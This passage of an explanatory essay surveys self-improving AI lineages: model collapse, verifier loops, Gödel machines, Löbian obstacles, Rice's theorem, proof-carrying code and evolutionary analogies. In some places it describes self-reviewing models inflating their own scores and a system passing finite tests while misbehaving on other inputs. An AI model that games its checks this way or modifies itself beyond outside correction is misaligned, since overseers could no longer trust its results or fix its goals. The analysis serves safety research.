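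The exponential growth in this example comes from discounting rather than gradual deterioration, so the example is a poor model of bugs accumulating in software. With the same *ε* and a discount factor of 0.999, the limit at step 1,001 would be only about 0.003. Tětek and colleagues argue that the problem still matters if designers included the discount only because planning far ahead is computationally difficult. People alive at step 1,147 would not consider their own time nearly worthless.

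The result also describes a worst case, in which the agent can make any modification at any time and nobody outside it can correct its goals, knowledge or behaviour. Tětek and colleagues claim only that, without further assumptions, nobody can rule out a real agent doing this badly. If, every 100 steps, an external check ensured that the agent was again within 0.001 of the best it could do from that point, the limit would never rise above 0.003. It would be harder for the agent to do this itself. Tětek and colleagues note that even if it knew it was imperfect, its reasoning about the problem would be subject to the same errors.

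### Model collapse

Errors also accumulate in real models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied series of models in which each model learns from the output of the one before. They found that the models degenerate, a process they call model collapse. Early on, the models lose rare cases. Later, their output becomes much less varied and barely resembles the original data.

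Errors can add up even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose each model learns from 1,000 words written by its predecessor, and one particular word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each time. There is a 37% chance that it never appears in the sample. If it doesn't, the next model never writes it, so no later model can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues with samples of fixed size, eventually only one word will be left. In practice, errors also arise because the model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

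For their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write a continuation of each block. This produced an artificial dataset the size of the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation, and they repeated the process for later generations. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real text, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real data had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher, though they still kept part of what the first one had learned. When the researchers mixed in 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

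The text itself deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about the design of medieval church towers, the first model continued with dubious architectural history. Five generations later, the model listed languages, and by the ninth it listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition in case that was the cause, but perplexity doubled.

In these experiments, faults arise and pass to the next generation, and nothing tests for them. The experiments support the claim that errors accumulate in an unchecked lineage, but they are weaker evidence about self-improvement because nobody was trying to make the later models better.

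In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most research on model collapse had each generation's data replace the old data, which developers have little reason to discard. The team trained a series of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Error on test data rose every time a model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it. Error still rose, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but contained only synthetic stories, so the larger amount of data does not by itself explain the difference.

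They explain the difference with a much simpler model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of new error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times what it was after the first. If data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only a fraction 1/*i* of the dataset, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The total is then

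*1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²*

times the original error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its original size in one case and 1.63 times in the other. This is the same series that kept the property alive in the model of falling risks above.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "original" data were synthetic too. Keeping the original data unchanged seems to matter more than whether people wrote it. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that in models that generate pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and later models lost details such as glasses. A limit on the error also guarantees only that the models won't collapse, not that they will improve, and in the straight-line model no later generation is better than the first.

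More recent papers disagree about how much real data a lineage needs, partly because they use "collapse" to mean different things. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable with purely synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This does not contradict the results on accumulation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean getting steadily worse, and a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed share of real data does not prevent collapse, but a sufficient amount of human data does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives real human data as the standard remedy.

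### Checking the data before reusing it

AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games and got better, because the rules determined who won each one. This suggests that checking synthetic data before training on it is another remedy.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. The verifier can be a person or a better model. In a mathematical setting similar to the straight-line model, the paper proves that this checking can improve the model at first, because it removes random errors. Over many rounds, with enough data, the model converges on what the verifier treats as correct. The model therefore approaches the truth if the verifier is exactly right, but if the verifier is slightly wrong, the early gains level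 off or reverse as the model picks up the verifier's errors. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but does not change the result it leads to.

In another experiment, an image model was trained on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained 40 times on its own output. Each time, a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the best retrained model scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000 pictures. Without a verifier, the images degenerated badly, and with weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or even declined. Retraining therefore transferred much of the verifier's knowledge to the model, but the model did not surpass one trained on the verifier's own data. Unlike a proof checker, a learned verifier can also pass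 its mistakes on to the model.

The verifier stays fixed in all these experiments. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) let it change with the model, which matches the premise about faulty judges. They repeatedly fine-tuned code-writing models on the models' own programs, selecting 5,000 samples each round. Some lineages had no review, others had fixed external filters, such as a check that the program compiles, and in the rest the current model reviewed its own code.

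Self-review sometimes looked good at first but later stopped filtering out bad code. In the clearest case, the model gave its own programs higher and higher scores while solving fewer and fewer benchmark problems. Song and colleagues proved that once a reviewer is equally likely to accept anything the model writes, the result is the same as having no review.

Lineages with fixed filters declined less, but every lineage still ended below its starting point, including those with external review. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the filters tested little. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer, so the models kept writing code that ran while getting worse at solving the problems.

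## Proving that a rewrite is sound before making it

For a very long lineage, testing may never make rewrites safe enough. In the simple model above, a property has a 90% chance of surviving a billion rewrites only if the risk of losing it in each rewrite is about one in ten billion. Showing by testing alone that a rewriting method is that reliable would require about 30 billion rewrites without a single loss. A proof can cover every case, so the strictest form of designed self-improvement requires a system to prove that a rewrite is good before making it.

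### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that runs a problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The problem solver can be any ordinary program for the task. The proof searcher looks for provably good changes to the computer's software, including the searcher itself.

The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. They describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, what each computation costs, which inputs count as reward, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include standard arithmetic, probability theory, and the machine's complete initial code. Including the code is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself. The axioms also define a utility function *u*, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

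The searcher then runs short programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has observed about its own state, so they cannot produce an invalid proof. They also propose replacement software. The machine makes the switch only when a proof ends in a statement of the form

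*u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)*

Time *t* is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. After *t*, the machine runs the replacement program, which may overwrite everything except the parts the hardware controls, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses the concern that a machine that takes the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes the value of everything it might find later. Suppose a 10% speed-up is available now, but adopting it would prevent the machine from finding a 50% speed-up tomorrow. If waiting is worth more than switching and the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that switching is better. "Optimal" here means better than waiting, judged by the axioms and utility function that the designers supplied.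 If either is wrong, a switch can be provably optimal in this sense and still be a mistake.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If these programs use ten different instructions, and the shortest one that finds a useful proof is 100 instructions long, the search could take about 10¹⁰⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's analysis treats this factor as a constant because it does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but it would have to find the first proof with the original searcher. The axioms are also a serious difficulty, because a robot's designers would have to describe the world in formal logic in enough detail to prove that one program will earn more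 reward there than another.

Even with unlimited time, the machine may have to pass up real improvements, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt unproved improvements and then test whether they work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, also uses tests instead of proofs.

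Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that the first one affects. He gives doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher as an easy case, since the gain should be well worth the small effort. But a faster searcher mainly makes later rewrites happen sooner. This helps only if those rewrites are improvements, and the machine's only assurance of this is that it will have proved so beforehand. To justify the speedup, the machine therefore seems to need the principle that whatever it proves is true, which no consistent system of this kind can prove about itself.

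### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Let *T* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "*T* has a proof of φ". *T* can express such statements because it is possible to encode proofs as numbers. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

*if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ*

In words, *T* can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself.

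This is surprising because the statement in quotation marks sounds obviously true. The argument uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which means "if *L* has a proof, then φ is true". Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ. If *L* had a proof, *T* could prove that it did, and could then prove φ, so φ would be true by □φ → φ. *T* can carry out this whole argument, and its conclusion is *L* itself, so *T* has now proved *L*. *T* can also prove that *L* has a proof, and φ follows. If φ is "0 = 1", a system that proves that any proof it has of φ would be correct also proves that 0 = 1.

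Suppose an agent takes an action only if *T* proves the action safe. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The parent can read the successor's code and prove that □safe(*b*) holds for every action *b* the successor takes. But it needs □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*) to conclude that an action it has not examined is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this implication for every action also proves that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. So the parent cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

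A parent cannot predict every action of a more capable successor and prove each one safe, because a parent that could predict them all would already be as capable as the successor. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) argued that formal proof was the best available model of such reasoning, though they doubted that real agents would rely on proofs alone.

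A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let *T*+1 be *T* together with the assumption that everything *T* proves is true. An agent that uses *T*+1 can trust a successor that uses *T*, an agent that uses *T*+2 can trust one that uses *T*+1, and so on. A lineage that starts at *T*+100 can approve 100 successors this way before it reaches *T*. Replacing 100 with an infinite number, called an infinite ordinal, still allows only finitely many approvals, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

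With each step down, the agents also lose mathematical ability, so each machine is weaker than its maker, as in von Neumann's decline. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which then grows more heads. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The general result follows if we add the assumption that whatever those axioms prove is true. A lineage could therefore begin with an agent that can prove the general result and end with one that cannot.

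### Ways round the obstacle

The obstacle limits what a system can prove about itself, but the system may still be safe. If everything *T* proves is true, a lineage whose members act only on proofs in *T* will never take an unsafe action, even though no member can prove this. Designers who trust *T* could require every successor to keep the same proof checker, and each parent would only need to confirm that its successor has it. However, the lineage could not then improve its own logic.

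Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted each agent to use its own reasoning to approve a similar successor. They called this tiling because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. They found two rather strange partial solutions.

The first uses an endless sequence of systems, *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, in which each system can rely on the proofs of the next and none has to be weaker than the one before. Without further restrictions, however, *T*₀ can turn its own proofs into proofs in *T*₁ by renumbering them. It can then rely on its own proofs, which makes it inconsistent. To prevent this, *Tₙ* may rely on *Tₙ₊₁* only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. *T*₀ can check this condition for any particular *n* but cannot prove that it holds for every *n*, so the renumbering fails. As a side effect, *T*₀ proves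 that standard set theory is inconsistent.

The second solution adds an unknown whole number *k* to the system. If *k* is above zero, an agent may accept what its successor proves, with *k* reduced by one. The agent cannot prove that *k* won't soon reach zero, when it could no longer accept its successor's proofs, but people outside the system know that *k* can be as large as they like. It is unclear what *k* would mean to an agent that used this system to reason about the world.

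In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about the draft, Yudkowsky described these as partial technical solutions and said they were valuable for making deeper problems easier to state. One such problem was that nobody could describe a probabilistic version. He also thought Schmidhuber's criterion for switching was underspecified.

James Payor presented a much simpler solution in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). It builds on a toy problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it the code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. Taking the chocolate stands for whatever the designers want the lineage to keep doing. The natural definition of a good program is

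*good₁(X): X takes the chocolate, and if X accepts Y, then good₁(Y)*

Suppose *X* always takes the chocolate and accepts *Y* only if it can prove good₁(*Y*). *X* cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, because it would have to prove that every program it can prove good really is good. The earlier post reports Wei Dai's solution, in which *X* accepts *Y* if it can prove that *Y* takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that *X* would accept. *X* can then approve its copy, but the range of acceptable successors can never grow.

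Payor's solution is to change the end of the definition:

*good₂(X): X takes the chocolate, and if X accepts Y, then □good₂(Y)*

If *X* accepts only programs that it can prove good₂, the second condition is true by construction. *X* can therefore prove that it is good₂ itself, and accepts its copy. Anyone outside who trusts the proofs can also conclude that every program in the lineage takes the chocolate, though none has to prove this about all its descendants. The first program takes the chocolate and has a proof that its successor is good₂, so the successor also takes the chocolate and has a proof about the next program, and so on.

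Small differences in such definitions matter a great deal. An earlier idea was to allow an action if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that the action passes this same test. By Löb's theorem, every action then passes, however dangerous. Payor's definition avoids this problem because a program that refuses the chocolate fails immediately. But his example leaves out most of what makes real self-improvement hard, including uncertainty about the consequences of the successor's actions.

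### Trust without certainty

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can, without contradicting itself, be 99.9% confident that its later conclusions will be right. The remaining doubt does not have to compound over the generations. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they are consistent for every successor, so a lineage that keeps using them takes the risk that they are inconsistent only once.

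Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as prices for bets, and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent that reasons this way could have reasonable expectations about calculations it has not finished, including those of its successors. However, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport warn in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that the algorithm's early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent.

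Demski and colleagues also prove a tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agent follows a version of updateless decision theory, in which it responds to each situation with the action that looks best by the beliefs it held before learning which situation it is in. Forcing its later self to respond in a particular way is worth no more than forcing the best possible response. If the agent expects its later self to choose the best response anyway, letting it choose is worth at least as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

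The proof needs five assumptions:

- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as the same behaviour without it.
- It changes the response to only one situation and cannot force further modifications.
- The agent knows what rule it will follow later, though not which actions the rule will select.
- It is certain that its best later action does not depend on coordinating with its present one.
- It values its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best plan.

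Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes the theorem as requiring logical omniscience and a coherent prior, meaning initial beliefs that obey the laws of probability. It replaces the last assumption with a weaker one, that the agent undervalues its later choices by at most ε. A self-modification can then seem at most ε better than leaving itself alone, so the error does not grow during the proof. Under further conditions, a learning agent's average error falls to zero.

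But an average can fall to zero while mistakes continue forever at longer and longer intervals, and a single bad rewrite might ruin every later version of the agent. Demski and colleagues note that an agent also cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. Their theorem also covers only whether an agent keeps its way of making decisions, not how it could become more capable.

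In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a later paper that drops the special class of modifications whose effects are certain and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. According to *seeking collaborators*, Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results may be strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. The project description also concedes that tiling theorems are a long way from offering practical advice.

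### Rice's theorem and the next rewrite

A separate limit applies to checking arbitrary programs, which matters if a proposed successor looks nothing like the current system. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a test could always tell whether a program will ever delete your files. For any program *M*, you could write a new program that simulates *M* and deletes your files when the simulation ends. The new program would delete them only if *M* eventually stops, so the test would reveal whether *M* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such test can exist. Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out checking whether a program has fewer than 100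 lines.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. It represents self-modification as a rule Φ that takes a program's code *x* and returns its successor's code Φ(*x*). The successor's behavior must depend only on the original's behavior. The rule preserves a safety property for *x* if *x* and Φ(*x*) both have it or both lack it. If the rule removes the property from at least one program, and meets a technical condition about programs that never answer, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether the rule preserves the property. Rice's theorem applies because whether the rule preserves a program's safety is itself a property of what the program does.

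Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even when we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This does not follow. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the rule produces a successor that can return an answer only for the input 0. If the current program is safe, its successor is always unsafe, so an algorithm can decide the question by always returning "no". The undecidable question in this example is whether the current program is safe.

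The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor, given an input *n*, runs the old program on every input from 0 to *n* and gets stuck forever if any answer is 0. If the old program always answers, its successor always answers only if the old program never answers 0. No algorithm can decide this in every case, because the old program might answer 0 if some other program stops after exactly *n* steps, and 1 otherwise.

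### Refusing what the checker cannot verify

These theorems apply to an algorithm that must classify every program correctly. An acceptance test can avoid the problem by rejecting any change it cannot verify, without determining whether that change is safe.

If a program's last step doubles whatever whole number the rest of the program produces, and no rewrite can touch that step, then every version will output only even numbers. A checker can confirm this without understanding the rest of the program. The guarantee holds even if the program's behaviour keeps changing forever, whereas Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes, which would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. The reduction is small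 in this case, because everything before the last step can be any program.

The paper also shows that a system can always pass a checker that only tests it on finitely many inputs, by behaving correctly on exactly those inputs and misbehaving on the others. This is a good argument against relying only on tests. A checker that reads the code and verifies a proof can cover infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of work.

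In proof-carrying code, whoever proposes a change must also supply the proof. The checker can be small and simple. This weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that an adequate supervisor for a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor. The old version must stay in control until the check is finished, or the new one will act before the checker has verified it.

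The drawback is that the checker rejects some good changes, either because they have no proof or because nobody can find one that is short enough. Programmers already accept a mild form of this problem, since some compilers reject programs that would have run correctly. The programmer then rewrites the code in a form the compiler accepts, and a self-improving system could often rewrite a rejected change in the same way.

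However, a lineage that adopted only proven improvements would miss some useful ones. For example, it could not adopt a new training method that made models more capable for reasons nobody understood. Its growth might stop even though it kept its abilities and goals perfectly. A system could instead require proof only that a change preserves certain safety properties, and test whether the change is useful. It could also relax the safety requirement and accept a change when tests indicate that harm is sufficiently unlikely.

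### Cheaper proofs and what they can cover

A checker that demands proofs is of little use if each proof takes years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware), took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found in the code.

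A proof covers only the property that somebody has stated, no matter how little work the proof takes. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, but the specification itself could still be wrong.

A proof like this is also about code, but most of what a modern AI system does depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. The code that runs a language model mainly does multiplications with billions of these weights. Proving that it does every multiplication correctly would not show how the model will behave.

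Proving that a model has good goals would also require a formal definition of good goals. Memory errors have a precise definition, but nobody has written one for acting in people's interests. The Gödel machine avoids this difficulty by taking its utility function as an axiom. If the designers leave something important out of that function, the machine may prove that a rewrite is an improvement even though it destroys what they left out.

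For learned systems, proofs are more useful for the software around the model than for the model itself. A proof could have ruled out the earlier bug that counted timed-out tests as passes. Another could show that no program the model runs can alter its test results, if the hardware works as specified. Such proofs would make an external check much harder to corrupt, but people would still have to decide what to test for.

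## How biological evolution gains ability without foresight

Biological evolution has produced increasingly capable organisms for more than three billion years without specifications or proofs. Sceptics of designed self-improvement regard selection as the only proven route mainly because of this record. Mahoney exempted evolution from his doubts about self-improvement.

Evolution requires that organisms differ (variation), that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves (selection). Suppose one bacterium in a population of a million acquires a mutation that gives it 10% more offspring per generation than the others. If its first few descendants survive, its line will make up half the population after about 145 generations, even though no bacterium understands the mutation.

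*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) compares each mutation to a small medical trial. The mutant offspring is the treated patient, and its parent, which has nearly the same genes and lives in the same environment, is the control. Point mutations, which change a single letter of DNA, occur more or less regardless of whether they will help, much as a trial assigns treatments at random. Unlike a medical trial, evolution has no researcher who decides what to try next. The comparison fits best for organisms that reproduce asexually in an unchanging environment.

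### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The geneticist George Price found a general equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *w* be the number of offspring an organism has, *z* its value for the trait, and Δ*z* the average difference between its offspring and itself. A bar marks an average over the population, and *E* is the average over all parents:

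*w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)*

The first term, a covariance, is positive if organisms with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second covers any change between parent and offspring, including mutation. As Iacovacci notes, the equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any population but does not by itself explain what causes the change.

If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, which measures how much organisms differ in their number of offspring:

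*Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(w Δw)/w̄*

Without mutation, the second term is zero. A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher stated that the rate of increase equals the variance. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that this is exact for continuous growth rates, but that when fitness is measured as offspring per generation, the variance must be divided by the mean, as it is here.

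Suppose half of a population has one offspring each and the other half has three. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection raises the average by 0.5, to 2.5. Now suppose that a third of the fitter parents' offspring have a mutation that reduces their fitness to 1. These mutations lower the average by 0.5, which brings it back to 2. If mutation did any more harm than that, average fitness would fall even though selection still added 0.5.

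Without mutation, the average fitness in this example rises towards 3 and stops, because no individual in the population is fitter than that. Harris (2026) reviews this biology in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* before modelling AI systems that design their successors, and concludes that only very low mutation rates guarantee rising fitness. This guarantee is rather weak because it covers the spread of types that already exist, while new abilities come from mutation, and most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

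Rising fitness is also different from rising ability. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), Fisher thought that tougher competition usually cancels the gains from selection. If all the trees in a forest evolve to be taller, they reach higher than their ancestors did, but none gets more light than its neighbours.

### Why small changes are more likely to help

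Fisher also offered a geometric argument for small steps. He represented an organism with *n* traits as a point in *n*-dimensional space, at a distance *d* from the optimum, where every trait has its ideal value. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction and helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

With many traits, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the one that leads to the optimum. A step at exactly a right angle leaves the organism slightly further away, so a useful mutation has to make some progress in the right direction to compensate. By Pythagoras's theorem, it must move the organism at least *r*²/2*d* towards the optimum. The progress that a random step makes in any one direction is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of *r*/√*n*. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives Fisher's result, which Hwang,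 Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, state for large *n*:

*chance of benefit ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n/2d)*

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table uses 100 traits and a distance of 1.

| Size of mutation | Chance that it helps | Relative chance that it helps and spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 3.4 |
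| 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.09 |

The last column includes a correction by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. A new mutation starts in a single organism, which may die or fail to reproduce for unrelated reasons. In standard models, a mutation that increases fitness by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, and smaller advantages have proportionally smaller chances. If the advantage is proportional to the size of the mutation, medium-sized mutations contribute more to adaptation than tiny ones, even though they are less likely to be helpful.

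H. Allen Orr later worked out what this implies for a series of improvements. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains, the first steps are much larger than Fisher expected, and they shrink as the organism approaches the optimum. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* reports that more than 3,000 measured genetic effects in plants and stickleback fish closely match the distribution of sizes Orr predicted. The conclusion also depends on the optimum staying fixed. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that when the optimum moves, organisms with more traits adapt by larger steps, the opposite of the result for a fixed optimum.

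Large steps can fail even when they point in the right direction. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about populations whose average traits always move in the direction of higher fitness. In the simplest case, the population moves a fixed multiple of its distance from the peak each generation. With a multiple of 0.5, the distance halves each time. With 1.7, the population overshoots but still ends up closer than before. With 2.2, it lands 1.2 times as far away on the other side, so after ten generations it is about six times as far from the peak as when it started. The multiple depends on the amount of genetic variation and how sharply the peak curves.

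Real populations may rarely overshoot, since Ridenhour shows that they never do in a standard model of selection towards an optimum. But the same mathematics applies to some evolutionary algorithms, whose designers can choose how widely to search. A search with little variation settles on the nearest peak, while more variation can carry it across a valley, though not necessarily to somewhere better. In Ridenhour's example, a population with four times the safe amount of variation jumps from a higher peak to a lower one.

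Changes that help on their own can also be harmful together, a possibility Hwang and colleagues analyse in detail. If the optimum is 1 unit away and two mutations each move an organism 1.2 units towards it, either one alone leaves it 0.2 units away. Together they leave it 1.4 units away, which is worse than having neither. A system that tested each change separately against its original version, then adopted both, would not detect this harm.

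### How much copying error selection can tolerate

In the earlier model of a 1% risk per rewrite, a single series of versions eventually lost the property. Selection in a population can preserve an ability despite the same risk. Suppose each offspring has a 1% chance of losing an ability that nothing ever restores. If organisms with the ability leave 10% more offspring than those without it, the share of a very large population that has the ability will settle at about 89% and stay there indefinitely. Harmful errors keep occurring, but the organisms that have them leave fewer descendants. If the advantage is less than about 1%, the ability eventually disappears.

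The chemist Manfred Eigen described the general limit, called the error threshold, in 1971. Suppose a genome has *L* symbols and each has a probability *ε* of being copied wrongly. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *ε*)ᴸ, which is about *e*^(−*εL*). If the best genome produces *σ* times as many offspring as the average of the others, it can maintain itself only if *σe*^(−*εL*) is greater than 1, or

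*L < ln σ / ε*

For example, if the best genome has ten times as many offspring as the others and one symbol in 10,000 is miscopied, the limit on genome length is about 23,000 symbols. At 20,000 symbols, 13.5% of the copies are perfect, so the best genome leaves 1.35 perfect copies for every offspring the others leave. At 30,000, only 5% are perfect, so it leaves 0.5 and the population loses it despite its tenfold advantage.

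*Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (2012) restates the limit as a mutation rate per genome. Selection stops working when the rate of harmful mutations reaches the difference in fitness between the best type and the rest. More complex organisms therefore need more accurate copying. Modern cells have enzymes that correct copying errors, but encoding those enzymes takes a lot of genome, so it is hard to explain how early life got past the limit.

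Eigen's simplest model assumes that one genome is best and all the others are equally inferior. If some genomes tolerate errors better than others, the population may not settle on the fittest one. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate on a smooth fitness peak, which depends on the peak's height and on its width compared with a typical mutation. For organisms with two traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports a growth rate of 0.76, while a peak half as high but ten times as wide supports 0.90. The organisms on the wider peak win because most offspring born on the narrow peak fall off it. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed it.

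Selection can favour designs that still work when something goes wrong, even if they perform somewhat worse than fragile ones. This helps keep capability stable, but a lineage that makes many copying errors may be unable to keep its best designs.

### Evolution in flasks

The biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into 12 flasks on 24 February 1988, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. Researchers have moved 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose every day since, apart from interruptions such as the pandemic. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete directly with their descendants. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU*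 (2025) reported that the experiment had reached 82,000 generations and was continuing.

The early improvements were large and came in steps, as Orr's theory would suggest, and then progress slowed. To find out whether it would stop, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They tested nine of the 12 populations, because the others no longer suited the method. All nine kept improving, by an average of 5.1% over those 20,000 generations.

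They compared this with predictions from two formulas fitted to earlier data. In one, fitness levels off at about 1.7 times that of the ancestor, and the predicted gain was 1.3%. The other has no upper limit:

*w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095*

where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. It predicted a gain of 3.9%, much closer to the result but still somewhat too low. Gains under this formula continue forever but become extremely slow. Fitness would reach twice the ancestor's level after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. In terms of growth stability, the bacteria neither stop improving nor come anywhere near an explosion. No experiment can show that improvement is unlimited, but these populations have shown no sign of a ceiling in a very simple environment.

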